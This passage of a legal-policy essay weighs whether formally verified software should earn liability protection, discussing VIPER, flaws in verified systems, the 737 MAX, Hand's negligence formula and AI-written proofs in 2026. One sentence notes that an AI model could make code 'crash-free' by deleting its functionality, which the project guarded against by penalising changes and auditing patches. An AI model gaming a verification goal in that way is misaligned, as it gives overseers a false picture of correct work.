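On this comparison, full immunity is hard to defend because it makes a difference only when harm occurs despite the proof. A presumption limited to the proved property is fairer, but it rewards the vendor less. A liability cap addresses a separate concern, a defect that affects every user at once, and that risk has little to do with whether the vendor has a proof.

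### Whether protection would produce more proofs

Supporters could answer that a generous reward is justified if it leads vendors to verify programs they would otherwise only test. In the earlier example, a vendor's defects cost its customers $1 million a year. The vendor could halve that cost with $150,000 of testing or cut it by 80% with a proof. The table shows what happens if a vendor with a proof receives full immunity.

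| Yearly cost of the proof | Share of losses customers recover without immunity | Vendor's choice | Total cost, precaution plus harm | Harm that customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | all | changes from testing to proof | rises from $650,000 to $800,000 | rises from nothing to $200,000 |
| $350,000 | half | changes from testing to proof | falls from $650,000 to $550,000 | falls from $250,000 to $200,000 |
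| $200,000 | all | proof in either case | stays at $400,000 | rises from nothing to $200,000 |

Immunity hurts customers who already recover all their losses, because it either persuades the vendor to buy a proof that costs more than it saves or rewards the vendor for a proof it would have bought anyway. It helps customers only in the middle row, where the law compensates them poorly and the proof is moderately priced. If customers recover only a tenth of their losses, a vendor without a proof pays an average of $100,000 a year in damages, so immunity will not persuade it to buy a proof that costs more than that.

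The case for limiting liability favours modest protection over immunity. If a legislature could make vendors pay for all the harm they cause, it would not need to offer immunity to encourage proofs. The remaining reasons for protection are unpredictable verdicts and ruinous total damages, which a presumption in the vendor's favour and a cap on damages address more directly than immunity.

### Objections and replies

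Any limit leaves some victims with less than they lost, which Musser concedes and regards as a basic feature of tort law. He also raises the economic objection that if a seller cannot charge enough to cover the harm its product does, the product probably does more harm than good, and a cap subsidises it. The evidence on caps for medical malpractice damages is mixed. One study he cites found that they steadied insurance markets, while another, on Texas, found that they reduced patient safety without lowering costs or attracting doctors.

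Supporters of the cap can reply that an unlimited claim may be worth little more than a capped one. If the pump maker and its insurer could raise only $8 million, the 20 patients would get $400,000 each without a cap, compared with $250,000 under it. The cap falls $1.75 million short of each patient's loss but costs them only $150,000, which is still a serious amount for an injured person. Musser worries mostly about financial losses that spread to huge numbers of people, so a legislature could exempt bodily injury from the cap without giving up much of his argument.

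Large companies might also write the standard to suit themselves. Dempsey expected the industry to press for weak, broadly worded rules. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn of the opposite, that established firms might lobby for expensive and less effective requirements because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Certification can also put smaller firms at a disadvantage. Bambauer and Teplinsky cite the Defense Department's scheme for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity as a warning about cost, although the SAFETY Act, which protects sellers of certified anti-terrorism products, also relies on certification. Proofs could partly avoid these problems, because a statute could accept any proof that passes a free, public checker, whoever wrote it. Companies would still fight over which properties to require.

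That choice matters because a maker could prove something trivial and claim the reward. A regulator could publish the properties required for each kind of product, but it would make mistakes too. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. Bambauer and Teplinsky add that a required minimum can become a maximum, because a company already protected from liability may see no gain in doing more.

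Limiting the protection to the property proved would remove most of the reward for trivial proofs. A maker that had proved only that its motor never runs backwards would get a presumption of care only in lawsuits about motors running backwards. To get useful protection, it would have to prove something patients care about.

Open-source authors could not afford proofs, but few people want to make them liable. An Atlantic Council survey covered 123 articles on software liability, and according to Musser, none endorsed liability for open-source developers. Musser's proposed limit would exempt them automatically because they have no customers. Schneier makes a similar point about free software and suggests that, if courts don't recognize it, legislators could pass a law like those that protect Good Samaritans.

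Volunteers who maintain free libraries could still end up doing verification work, because a vendor that wants protection must also prove properties of the libraries in its product and may press the maintainers to do it. Each vendor would prefer to wait for another to pay for a proof, since everyone can use it once it is published. A statute could reduce this waiting by protecting only vendors that paid for a proof or contributed to a shared fund for one, but a regulator would then have to decide what counts as a fair contribution.

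## The case against giving proofs legal weight

Sceptics doubt the assumption behind proof-based warranties and safe harbours, that a proof helps to answer a legal question. A proof of correctness shows that a description of a program matches a description of what the program should do, while a court must decide whether a product was unreasonably unsafe and whether it hurt somebody. Sceptics would let a maker show its proof to a jury, as it might show a good test report, but would not attach any presumption, damage cap or immunity to it.

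### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher Fetzer (1988) made the most sweeping objection in *Program verification*, arguing that the idea of verifying programs rests on an ambiguity. In his view, people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee how a program running on a computer will behave, because that is a physical process. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

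A proof that an infusion pump's software limits the dose to 10 units an hour can be correct, and the pump may still deliver 15 if heat damages the memory chip that holds its running total.

Fetzer did not think that checking programs by computer would help. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes him asking, "How do we verify the verifiers?" The verifying program also runs on a physical machine, so a second program would have to verify the first, and a third would have to verify the second.

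Verification specialists reacted angrily to Fetzer's article. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, said that the article fell below minimal standards of scholarship and that Fetzer was wrong to think verification aimed at an absolute guarantee. Decades later, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) still wondered what Fetzer had been thinking.

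The specialists seem right about engineering, but their reply supports much of the sceptics' legal case. If verification was never meant to provide certainty about a physical machine, a statute should not treat a proof as providing it. But Fetzer's argument does not justify ignoring proofs altogether, because a stress calculation for a bridge also describes an idealised bridge and is still good evidence that the engineer was careful.

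### The VIPER affair

In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, were then designing a microprocessor called VIPER for such systems. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes what happened to VIPER in *Knowing Machines*.

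The team described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do to the chip's registers and memory. The second listed the steps within an instruction, the third showed the chip's main components, and the last described the logic gates in enough detail to control chip-making equipment. Proving that each level matched the one above would show that the gates did what the instructions required.

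At the end of 1986 the team wrote that it had used mathematical methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification". The team made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished, but the technical press reported a mathematical proof that VIPER had no design faults. In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract with the ministry to sell the chip's software tools. It also bought a licence for the system customers would use to build prototypes.

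Meanwhile the proof had stalled. The laboratory had asked Cambridge University to check the upper levels by computer, and Avra Cohn did the work. She first proved that the second level matched the top one. The team's leader, John Cullyer, had done this on paper in three weeks, but the computer version took six months and more than a million steps. It also established rather little, since, as Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, it covered only the flow of events within each instruction and not the chip's arithmetic. She then worked on the third level for more than 7 million steps and stopped in 1988 with the proof incomplete.

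Cohn also worried about how buyers would interpret the word "verified." She pointed out that a proof connects two models, one of what the designers intended and one of the physical chip. Nobody can prove that either model is accurate, because the intention is in the designers' heads and engineers can only observe and measure the chip.

Cohn had seen small errors in the models at VIPER's top two levels, though they did not seem to affect the finished chips. She also made a mistake of her own when she turned the diagram of components into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the wrong version, and found the slip only later, by an unsystematic inspection. The top level also left out some safety features, such as the chip's ability to stop when the memory took too long to answer, so even a complete proof would not have covered them.

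NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing its own verified processor. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found too little evidence for the claim about the gates. The VIPER team had checked the gates by simulation, after informally translating the design from one language to another. Brock and Hunt also noticed that nothing in the formal work showed that VIPER's addition operation computed the sum of two integers. Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. John Kershaw, who by then led the project, conceded in a foreword that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device, as Fetzer and others had said.

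Charter believed it had lost money as a result. It first sought compensation informally, then went to members of parliament and the press. In January 1991 it took the ministry to the High Court, and one of its complaints was that describing VIPER as proved had misled it. The ministry contested the case vigorously. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so the court never ruled on the claim.

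A judge would have had to decide what a mathematical proof is. Charter could have relied on the logicians' definition, a sequence of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. VIPER's chain of reasoning did not meet that definition. After the litigation ended, Martyn Thomas, who then ran Praxis, defended the claim of proof, arguing that most of mathematics would fail the same test and that the looser standards of working mathematicians were good enough.

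The outcome of Charter's lawsuit against the ministry was uncertain. Nobody had found a bug in the chips, and VIPER had sold badly for other reasons. It was slow and simple, buyers preferred processors they already knew, and government policy barred the ministry from requiring its use. One defence project and a signalling system for Australian railway crossings adopted it. The ministry could have blamed Charter's losses on the weak market, and Charter could have replied that it entered that market only because of the claim of proof.

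MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a proof, and the VIPER dispute nearly proved them right. MacKenzie expected later cases to dispute the rules of logic used inside proofs. One candidate was the rule that something can be shown to exist by deriving a contradiction from its absence, which some mathematicians reject. No such case has become widely known. Disputes over the word "proof" are also easier to avoid now, because a contract or statute can name a proof checker, which would reject a proof with missing steps. But a proof checker does not address Cohn's concern about whether the models are accurate.

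### Where verified software has failed

Researchers have since tested verified software extensively. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, and compared the outputs of the translated programs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The testers used about six years of processor time on one version of CompCert and found no wrong translations.

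In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers even if some of them crash. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some bugs made servers crash, and others gave clients wrong results. The researchers traced the bugs to false assumptions that the proofs relied on. In one system, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which the proof did not allow for.

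A more recent case involves zlib, a very widely used compression library. AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Anthropic's model Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs, for about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs.

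It found two flaws. A 156-byte file labelled as holding several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to write an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. A proof about the infusion pump would catch this kind of overflow, but the proofs about the zlib code assumed that the runtime was correct.

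| Verified software | Flaws found | Where they were | Flaws in the proved part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested by Yang and colleagues | a small number | the front end, which then had no proof | none |
| Three distributed systems, tested by Fonseca and colleagues | 16 | 11 in the unproved code around the system, 3 in specifications, 2 in verification tools | none |
| zlib in Lean, tested by Gopinathan | 2 | 1 in the runtime, 1 in the unproved part that reads archive files | none |

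The VIPER team's own review, *VIPER project*, located most of the difficulties at the interfaces between different formal languages, or between a formal description and an informal one.

Testing cannot show that the proved parts had no flaws, and the distributed systems were research prototypes. Still, defenders can cite the last column as evidence that proofs worked wherever anyone applied them, while sceptics can cite it as evidence that every flaw a customer could have encountered lay outside the proof, where the makers had done nothing to earn legal protection.

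### When the specification is wrong

Engineers can at least work on closing the gaps in what a proof covers. The hardest cases sceptics raise are programs that meet their specification exactly and still hurt people.

Kaner found it unsatisfactory to define a defect either as a failure to meet the specification or as unfitness for use. He saw this as a general problem with rules that are simpler than the situations they classify. A safe harbour for verified software would in effect adopt the first definition, and injured people would bear the losses when that definition is wrong.

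Product law also covers much more than conformity. Kaner gives eleven examples of what a court would probably consider when deciding whether a software company was negligent. A proof bears directly on perhaps three of them: how the program handles errors, how much of its behaviour the testing covered and how hard the company looked for bugs. It has little to do with whether the company knew of a problem, how it treated complaints or whether its manual led people into danger. Courts also expect products to be safe under foreseeable misuse. Kaner says user errors cause 90% of industrial accidents and that manufacturers have to plan for them.

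AI may make bad specifications more common, since a model can write the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, describes a test in which researchers gave an AI tool a false step of algebra, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated the step into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In a separate benchmark, leading models wrote descriptions of real systems that were almost always valid in form but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time.

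Rushby wrote in 2009 that wrong requirements seemed to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and cited several aircraft incidents. In a later example, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

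MCAS met its requirements. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an erroneous activation within seconds, and its manuals did not explain the function to them before the first crash. If Boeing had proved that the code always moved the tail by the specified amount when the selected sensor read above the threshold, the proof would have held on both flights that crashed.

Defenders of verification can partly answer the MCAS example. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and to act only once each time they indicate too steep an angle. Engineers could have specified a property such as "no single faulty sensor can make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly" and found that the original design violated it. Rushby recommends challenging a specification in this way, by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it. But somebody has to think of the right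 challenge, and Boeing's engineers either did not think of it or did not get the design changed. Boeing had also intended a cockpit warning that the two sensors disagreed to be standard on every aircraft, but the software enabled it only for airlines that had bought an optional display. A proof against the requirements should have caught that mistake.

In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the victims of the Ethiopian crash. If the law had given verified software full immunity, Boeing might have had an argument for paying them nothing over MCAS.

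### What defenders reply

Defenders accept most of these facts but dispute how much follows from them. Proofs remove whole classes of defect. In Gopinathan's experiment, 106 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, although the ordinary zlib has had such errors for decades. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, called the program one of the most memory-safe it had analysed. A court that ignored such a proof would discard good evidence about one possible cause of an accident.

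They also argue that assumptions are easier to deal with once they are written down. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (Goguen, 2006) lists the conditions under which a chip with verified logic works as intended. The factory must make it correctly, somebody must install it correctly and give it the right power and data, and the user must not override its warnings. A lawyer could assign responsibility for each condition to a named party, much as the pump warranty could divide its assumptions between the maker and the hospital.

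Untested software depends on the same assumptions, but its maker seldom lists them. Cohn noted that the assumptions appear as conditions in a formal theorem but tend to be missing from advertising. She wanted sellers to say at what level they had verified a device. Goguen thought one might well argue that knowingly making misleading claims about the reliability of a critical system should be a crime. A milder rule would require anyone who advertises a proof to publish its conditions in words a buyer can understand.

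Some risks are hard to assign this way. Volunteers or a non-profit may maintain a runtime that thousands of companies use, and they could not pay for the losses if it failed. Users cannot reasonably bear the risk that the specification misses their needs, because most of them never see the specification. The maker should bear that risk, even if its engineers followed the customer's instructions as they understood them. Once the maker accepts it, those who defend giving proofs legal weight hold nearly the same position as the sceptics, which is that the proof settles a narrow question and ordinary liability covers the rest.

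### The probability that a program is perfect

Courts and insurers rarely need certainty. Insurers want to know how much a risk will cost on average, and civil courts ask what is more likely than not. Rushby, building on an idea from the British researcher Bev Littlewood, suggests how a proof could give them a number to use.

Nobody can be sure that a particular program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, but an expert can judge how probable that is. The chance that the program fails on a randomly chosen use is then

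P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The first term is zero, because perfect software does not fail. In the second, the worst case is that imperfect software fails every time, which makes P(fails | imperfect) equal to 1. So

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

Testing cannot measure very rare failures. Random tests can establish failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The usual target for the most critical aircraft functions is around one failure in a billion flight hours, and Rushby cites an estimate that testing to that level could take 114,000 years.

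The chances of a flaw that he suggested for a carefully scrutinised proof add up to 0.00021, or about 1 in 4,800. An insurer could apply that to the infusion pump. If a bad dose order would injure 20 patients at $2 million each, the expected cost over the product's life is at most

0.00021 × $40 million = $8,400.

The calculation leaves out wrong requirements, which Rushby treats as a flaw in the safety argument for the whole system. If the insurer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the dose limit itself is wrong, that adds $400,000. With these numbers, which are invented but not unreasonable, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the requirements, as the sceptics said it would.

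The insurer would also need large reserves despite the low expected cost, because any flaw the proof missed would be in every copy of the software.

In court, the figure could help decide between causes. Suppose a patient receives an overdose, a faulty sensor causes one in 1 pump in 500 over its life, and experts accept the 1 in 4,800 figure for the software. If these are the only candidates, the software is to blame with a probability of at most

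0.00021 ÷ (0.00021 + 0.002) ≈ 10%,

well short of more likely than not, so the family should pursue the sensor. But if 20 patients on 20 pumps receive overdoses in the same month, independent sensor faults become a very unlikely explanation, and the court should become much more suspicious of the software, or of the specification.

Rushby mainly applies the idea to a pair of programs, a complex one that does the work and a simple, verified one that checks for danger. A pump might have a small monitor that cuts the motor if the dose goes over the limit. Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult input. Rushby and Littlewood show that engineers can multiply the chance that the main program fails by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, because whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on the input. If each chance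 is 1 in 10,000, the chance that both programs fail on a given use is at most 1 in 100 million. This calculation does not cover shared mistakes, such as somebody typing the same wrong dose limit into both programs, so an assessor has to add a separate allowance for common causes.

All these figures are degrees of belief. Two experts could estimate the chance of a flaw in the same proof at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Rushby himself wanted assessors to try the method on real systems, and he left open whether anyone could credibly claim 1 in a million. Insurers can use such numbers better than courts can, because they can compare their estimates with claims over many products and change their prices when the estimates are wrong.

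## Whether proof is cheap enough to be expected of vendors

In a negligence case, the jury must decide whether a careful vendor would have paid for a proof. That depends mostly on price. Vendors owe only reasonable care, which does not require spending $10 million to avoid $1 million of harm.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale hit them off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. Other tugs had heard a radio forecast of bad weather and taken shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working radio.

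The obvious defence was that hardly any tug companies supplied radios. In 1932 the case reached a federal appeals court in New York, where Judge Learned Hand found that only one company did, but still ruled against the tugs' owner. He agreed that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

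So a vendor cannot win simply by showing that its competitors don't verify their software. But Hand also noted that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable, and that a crew needed no special training to listen to a forecast. A claimant who compares proofs to radios has to show that ordinary vendors can afford proofs and use them.

Hand later turned the cost comparison into algebra, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand wrote B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of an accident without it and L for the loss the accident would cause. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

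B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the part of the expected loss it would prevent. A $60 lock that halves an expected loss of $100 saves only $50, so a careful owner could do without it.

Judges seldom have reliable numbers to put into the formula, and most juries are told only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. Still, under the formula, a proof that is too expensive now may not be once proofs get cheaper. Courts generally judge a precaution by what was available when the company acted, so a vendor that shipped a program in 2015 can point to 2015 prices. The state-of-the-art defence rests on the same idea.

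### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The usual benchmark is the operating-system kernel seL4, which Lim and colleagues estimate took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof in 2009, or 23 lines of proof and half a day of verification work for each line of C. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

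The seL4 proof took twenty person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, it cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. The team attributed nine of those years to research and tools that later projects could reuse. Without those nine years, the proof would still have cost about $250 per line.

Kleppmann thinks so few companies verified anything because, at these prices, proofs would have cost more than the bugs in most programs. He suspects developers also cared too little because users bear the cost of bugs, which is the problem liability is supposed to fix. But he thinks proofs would have been very expensive even for a developer that paid for all the harm. If he is right, most vendors that skipped proofs before AI could write them were not careless by Hand's test, even though the test includes everyone's losses.

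### What AI models proved in 2026

The October project by Anthropic and Theorem covered 239 small test programs for the 123 libraries. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code with random input. The no-crash proofs rely on the 64-megabyte limit and the models of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and they also assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget. The proofs cover only what the test programs do with a library.

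Anthropic's work on the no-crash proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to the same article, Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 239 entry points are only the successes.

Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs. Some had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic, and Lim and colleagues note that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. An AI model could prevent crashes simply by removing a program's functionality, so the project penalised changes to the code, rewarded proofs of which inputs a change affected, and audited every patch.

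*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports a deeper result from the same project, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. Such a proof rules out much more than crashes, since a program that never crashes can still return the wrong data.

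On 10 November Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it had used on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The agents proved selected security guarantees about compiled code, down to individual machine instructions. That code was a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026), so the proofs do not cover group chats or the app on a user's phone.

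The work took four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock 2026) reports DeepMind's estimate that such tasks used to take expert teams years. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and both times the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. This test is useful because a failed proof attempt does not by itself show whether the program is wrong or the prover is weak.

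DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the proof's length as over three million lines, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million for the study behind it. Schock's report, which appeared minutes after the announcement, gives over six million, and DeepMind edited its page about an hour later. The company may have replaced a count of everything the agents generated with a count of what the final theorems need. The difference hardly matters for the standard of care, since people don't write or read these lines.

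The October and November results have three weaknesses that matter to an ordinary vendor: the properties are narrow, the programs are small, and RISC-V is a much less common processor type than x86, which most PCs and servers use. The security company Zellic has begun to address the third. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process running an ordinary compiled x86 program. Leip credits the proof to leading AI models and expert human guidance, and describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V.

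The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified xv6 with AI agents in 102 days, including the time spent building their tools. They found ten bugs in the kernel. Their theorem covers crashes, power failures and what appears on the console, but it does not show that every process keeps making progress or that one process cannot observe another's data.

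| Project | Code that the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, to 2009 | a kernel of 8,700 lines | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6, 2026 | a kernel of 6,657 lines and a few small programs | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | 180 million | a few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | one test program for Signal's messaging | 3 to 6.5 million | four weeks |

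### What the new proofs cost

Projects publish prices less often than line counts. The clearest published price comes from the investment firm Paradigm, which used OpenAI's Codex to build and verify a compiler called Solidus. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* puts the work at over 1,700 hours, or about ten weeks, and roughly $150,000 at list prices. Paradigm warns that nobody has audited the result and that the verification probably has gaps.

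In 2026 Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the bill at $300,000, based on a comparable model's list price of $50 per million tokens, though Anthropic used an internal model and paid its own costs.

The same price gives a rough estimate of the October project's cost. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total number of lines in its title. If a line takes ten tokens, writing every line once would cost $90,000, or less than $400 per test program. The true cost was probably several times higher, because Claude also had to reason, read code and discard failed attempts.

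The xv6 project allows a rough comparison with seL4. Two people working full time for 102 days is about 0.56 person-years, which would cost $112,000 at the same salary. If the AI bill was $150,000, as it was for Paradigm's compiler, the total would be $262,000, or about $39 a line, roughly a twelfth of the seL4 rate.

An ordinary vendor would probably pay more than that. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are specialists who designed the method themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Experts also led most of the other projects with published results. At Microsoft, for example, one researcher did most of the supervising while agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for around 50 textbook data structures and algorithms in a few weeks (RiSE MSR, *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, 2026). Galois'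 *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI will make proofs much easier for non-experts, but Galois sells verification services.

On the other hand, updates now take much less work to verify. Any change to xv6's source code alters the compiled file, which breaks many of the proofs. Each time, an agent repaired them all within several hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have been willing to do this after every change. A vendor that releases an update each month would need 60 such repairs in five years.

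### Who writes the specifications

A vendor also has to pay for the specification, and AI has reduced that cost less. Kleppmann expected specification to be the remaining challenge but was optimistic about it. He thought writing a specification was vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help translate between ordinary language and mathematics, with a manageable risk of losing details. He expected that companies' habits, rather than the technology, would soon hold verification back. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks Kleppmann's main prediction, that AI would make formal verification mainstream, has already come true, although verified systems still turn out to have bugs.

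Lim and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the bottleneck has moved "from how to prove to what to prove", and that the October project avoided it by taking its specifications from tests written for other purposes. They want specifications that cover every legal way of using a library. In their method, one AI agent reads the code and documentation to work out the rules, such as that a program must open a file before reading it. Other agents write a test program that can make any legal sequence of calls, and check it against a formal statement of the rules. They produced specifications for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and published them as a challenge, because proofs that cover call sequences of any length will be harder than proofs that cover one fixed sequence.

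Tolmach and Klaus, who work in the verification business, agree about the bottleneck. They discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, about asking a Claude model to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. However, they think that letting the AI choose both the formal model and the specification works very well for finding errors but does not yet establish that the code is correct.

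The xv6 project gives evidence for both sides. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part, because the researchers discovered the weaknesses one at a time and each round took about an hour. Near the end, they asked an agent to confirm that the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about file recovery after a crash was empty, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. A vendor that relied on the proof checker alone would have missed the problem, because the checker accepted the theorem. Still, the two researchers fixed it and finished the whole kernel in 102 days.

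DeepMind divided the work similarly. According to Schock, experts decided what to prove, and people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of the proof code, people still had to review tens of thousands of lines.

### The formula applied to one program

Suppose a vendor sells a 20,000-line program that controls water-treatment plants. Each year there is a 1% chance that a defect causes $50 million of damage, and the program stays in use for five years. The expected harm is

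5 × 0.01 × $50 million = $2.5 million.

At the seL4 rate, proving the program correct takes 20,000 × 20 ÷ 8,700 ≈ 46 person-years and costs about $9.2 million. The table gives the result of Hand's test at that price and at lower ones.

| Price | Share of the harm the proof would prevent | Cost of the proof | Harm prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 rate | all | $9.2 million | $2.5 million | no |
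| a tenth of it | all | $0.92 million | $2.5 million | yes |
| a tenth of it | 30% | $0.92 million | $0.75 million | no |
| a hundredth of it | 30% | $0.09 million | $0.75 million | yes |

The estimate for xv6 suggests that experts can now realistically produce a proof for a tenth of the old cost. At that cost, the vendor is careless only if the proof would prevent more than about 37% of the harm. That share is hard to estimate and will often decide the case. A proof that the program never crashes would not catch a wrong chlorine limit, and researchers who tested verified software found its flaws outside the proved parts.

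The value of a proof also depends on the vendor's other precautions. If testing already halves the expected harm, a proof can prevent at most $1.25 million in harm. At a tenth of the seL4 rate, it would have to prevent about three-quarters of that to be worth its cost.

The price of the specification sets a lower limit on B. Praxis needed nearly a year to specify the Mondex certificate system. Three specialists working for a year to specify the water program would cost $600,000. Even if AI then wrote the proof for nothing, leaving out the proof would be careless only if it would have prevented at least 24% of the harm. The disagreement between Kleppmann and Lim's group therefore matters to a court, because B will soon be close to zero for many programs if Kleppmann is right, but will stay substantial for any property that users care about if Lim's group is right.

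### Which software passes now

The case for expecting proof is strongest for small, widely used libraries that read files or messages from strangers, such as compression and image libraries. An attacker can exploit one flaw in thousands of products, so the expected harm is large. The property to prove is also clear, since every user wants a library that never reads outside its own memory. In the October project, an AI model proved a version of this property for more than a hundred libraries within weeks, but a vendor cannot adopt those proofs as they are for a product that runs on x86. For new code, a memory-safe language such as Rust may remove most of the same risk more cheaply, and a vendor that used one would have a good answer to a claim that it should have bought a proof.

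Code that implements a published standard is nearly as strong a candidate, because the standard supplies most of the specification. Encryption code is the best example, and the Signal project covered that kind.

Proof can be worth its cost for small programs that control dangerous machines, because the harm is so severe. If the infusion pump's dose-limiting code has 5,000 lines and a proof costs $39 a line, the proof costs about $195,000. A bad dose order that injured 20 patients would cost $40 million. Leaving out the proof is careless if the proof would cut the chance of that event by more than about 0.5 percentage points over the product's life. Rushby's figures suggest that testing alone can hardly show that the risk is below that level, because a pump makes many thousands of dose decisions.

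Most large applications fail the test as whole programs. An office suite of ten million lines would cost $390 million to verify at $39 a line, its makers change it constantly, and nobody has precisely specified everything it should do. Parts of it could still pass, such as the code that opens documents sent by email. A solitaire game also fails, because its bugs do almost no harm.

Hand's formula works badly for shared code. Suppose 20 vendors use the same library, a proof of it costs $920,000, and the library's flaws would cost each vendor's customers $100,000 on average. The total harm is $2 million, so somebody ought to buy the proof. But each vendor, judged separately, would spend $920,000 to prevent at most $100,000 of harm, so a court applying the formula would find none of them negligent. Once anyone publishes a proof that fits the version and processor the vendors use, each vendor's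 burden falls to the cost of running a proof checker and reading the specification. A vendor that skipped even that would be in much the same position as the owner of the *T.J. Hooper*.

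## What a proof would count for in court today

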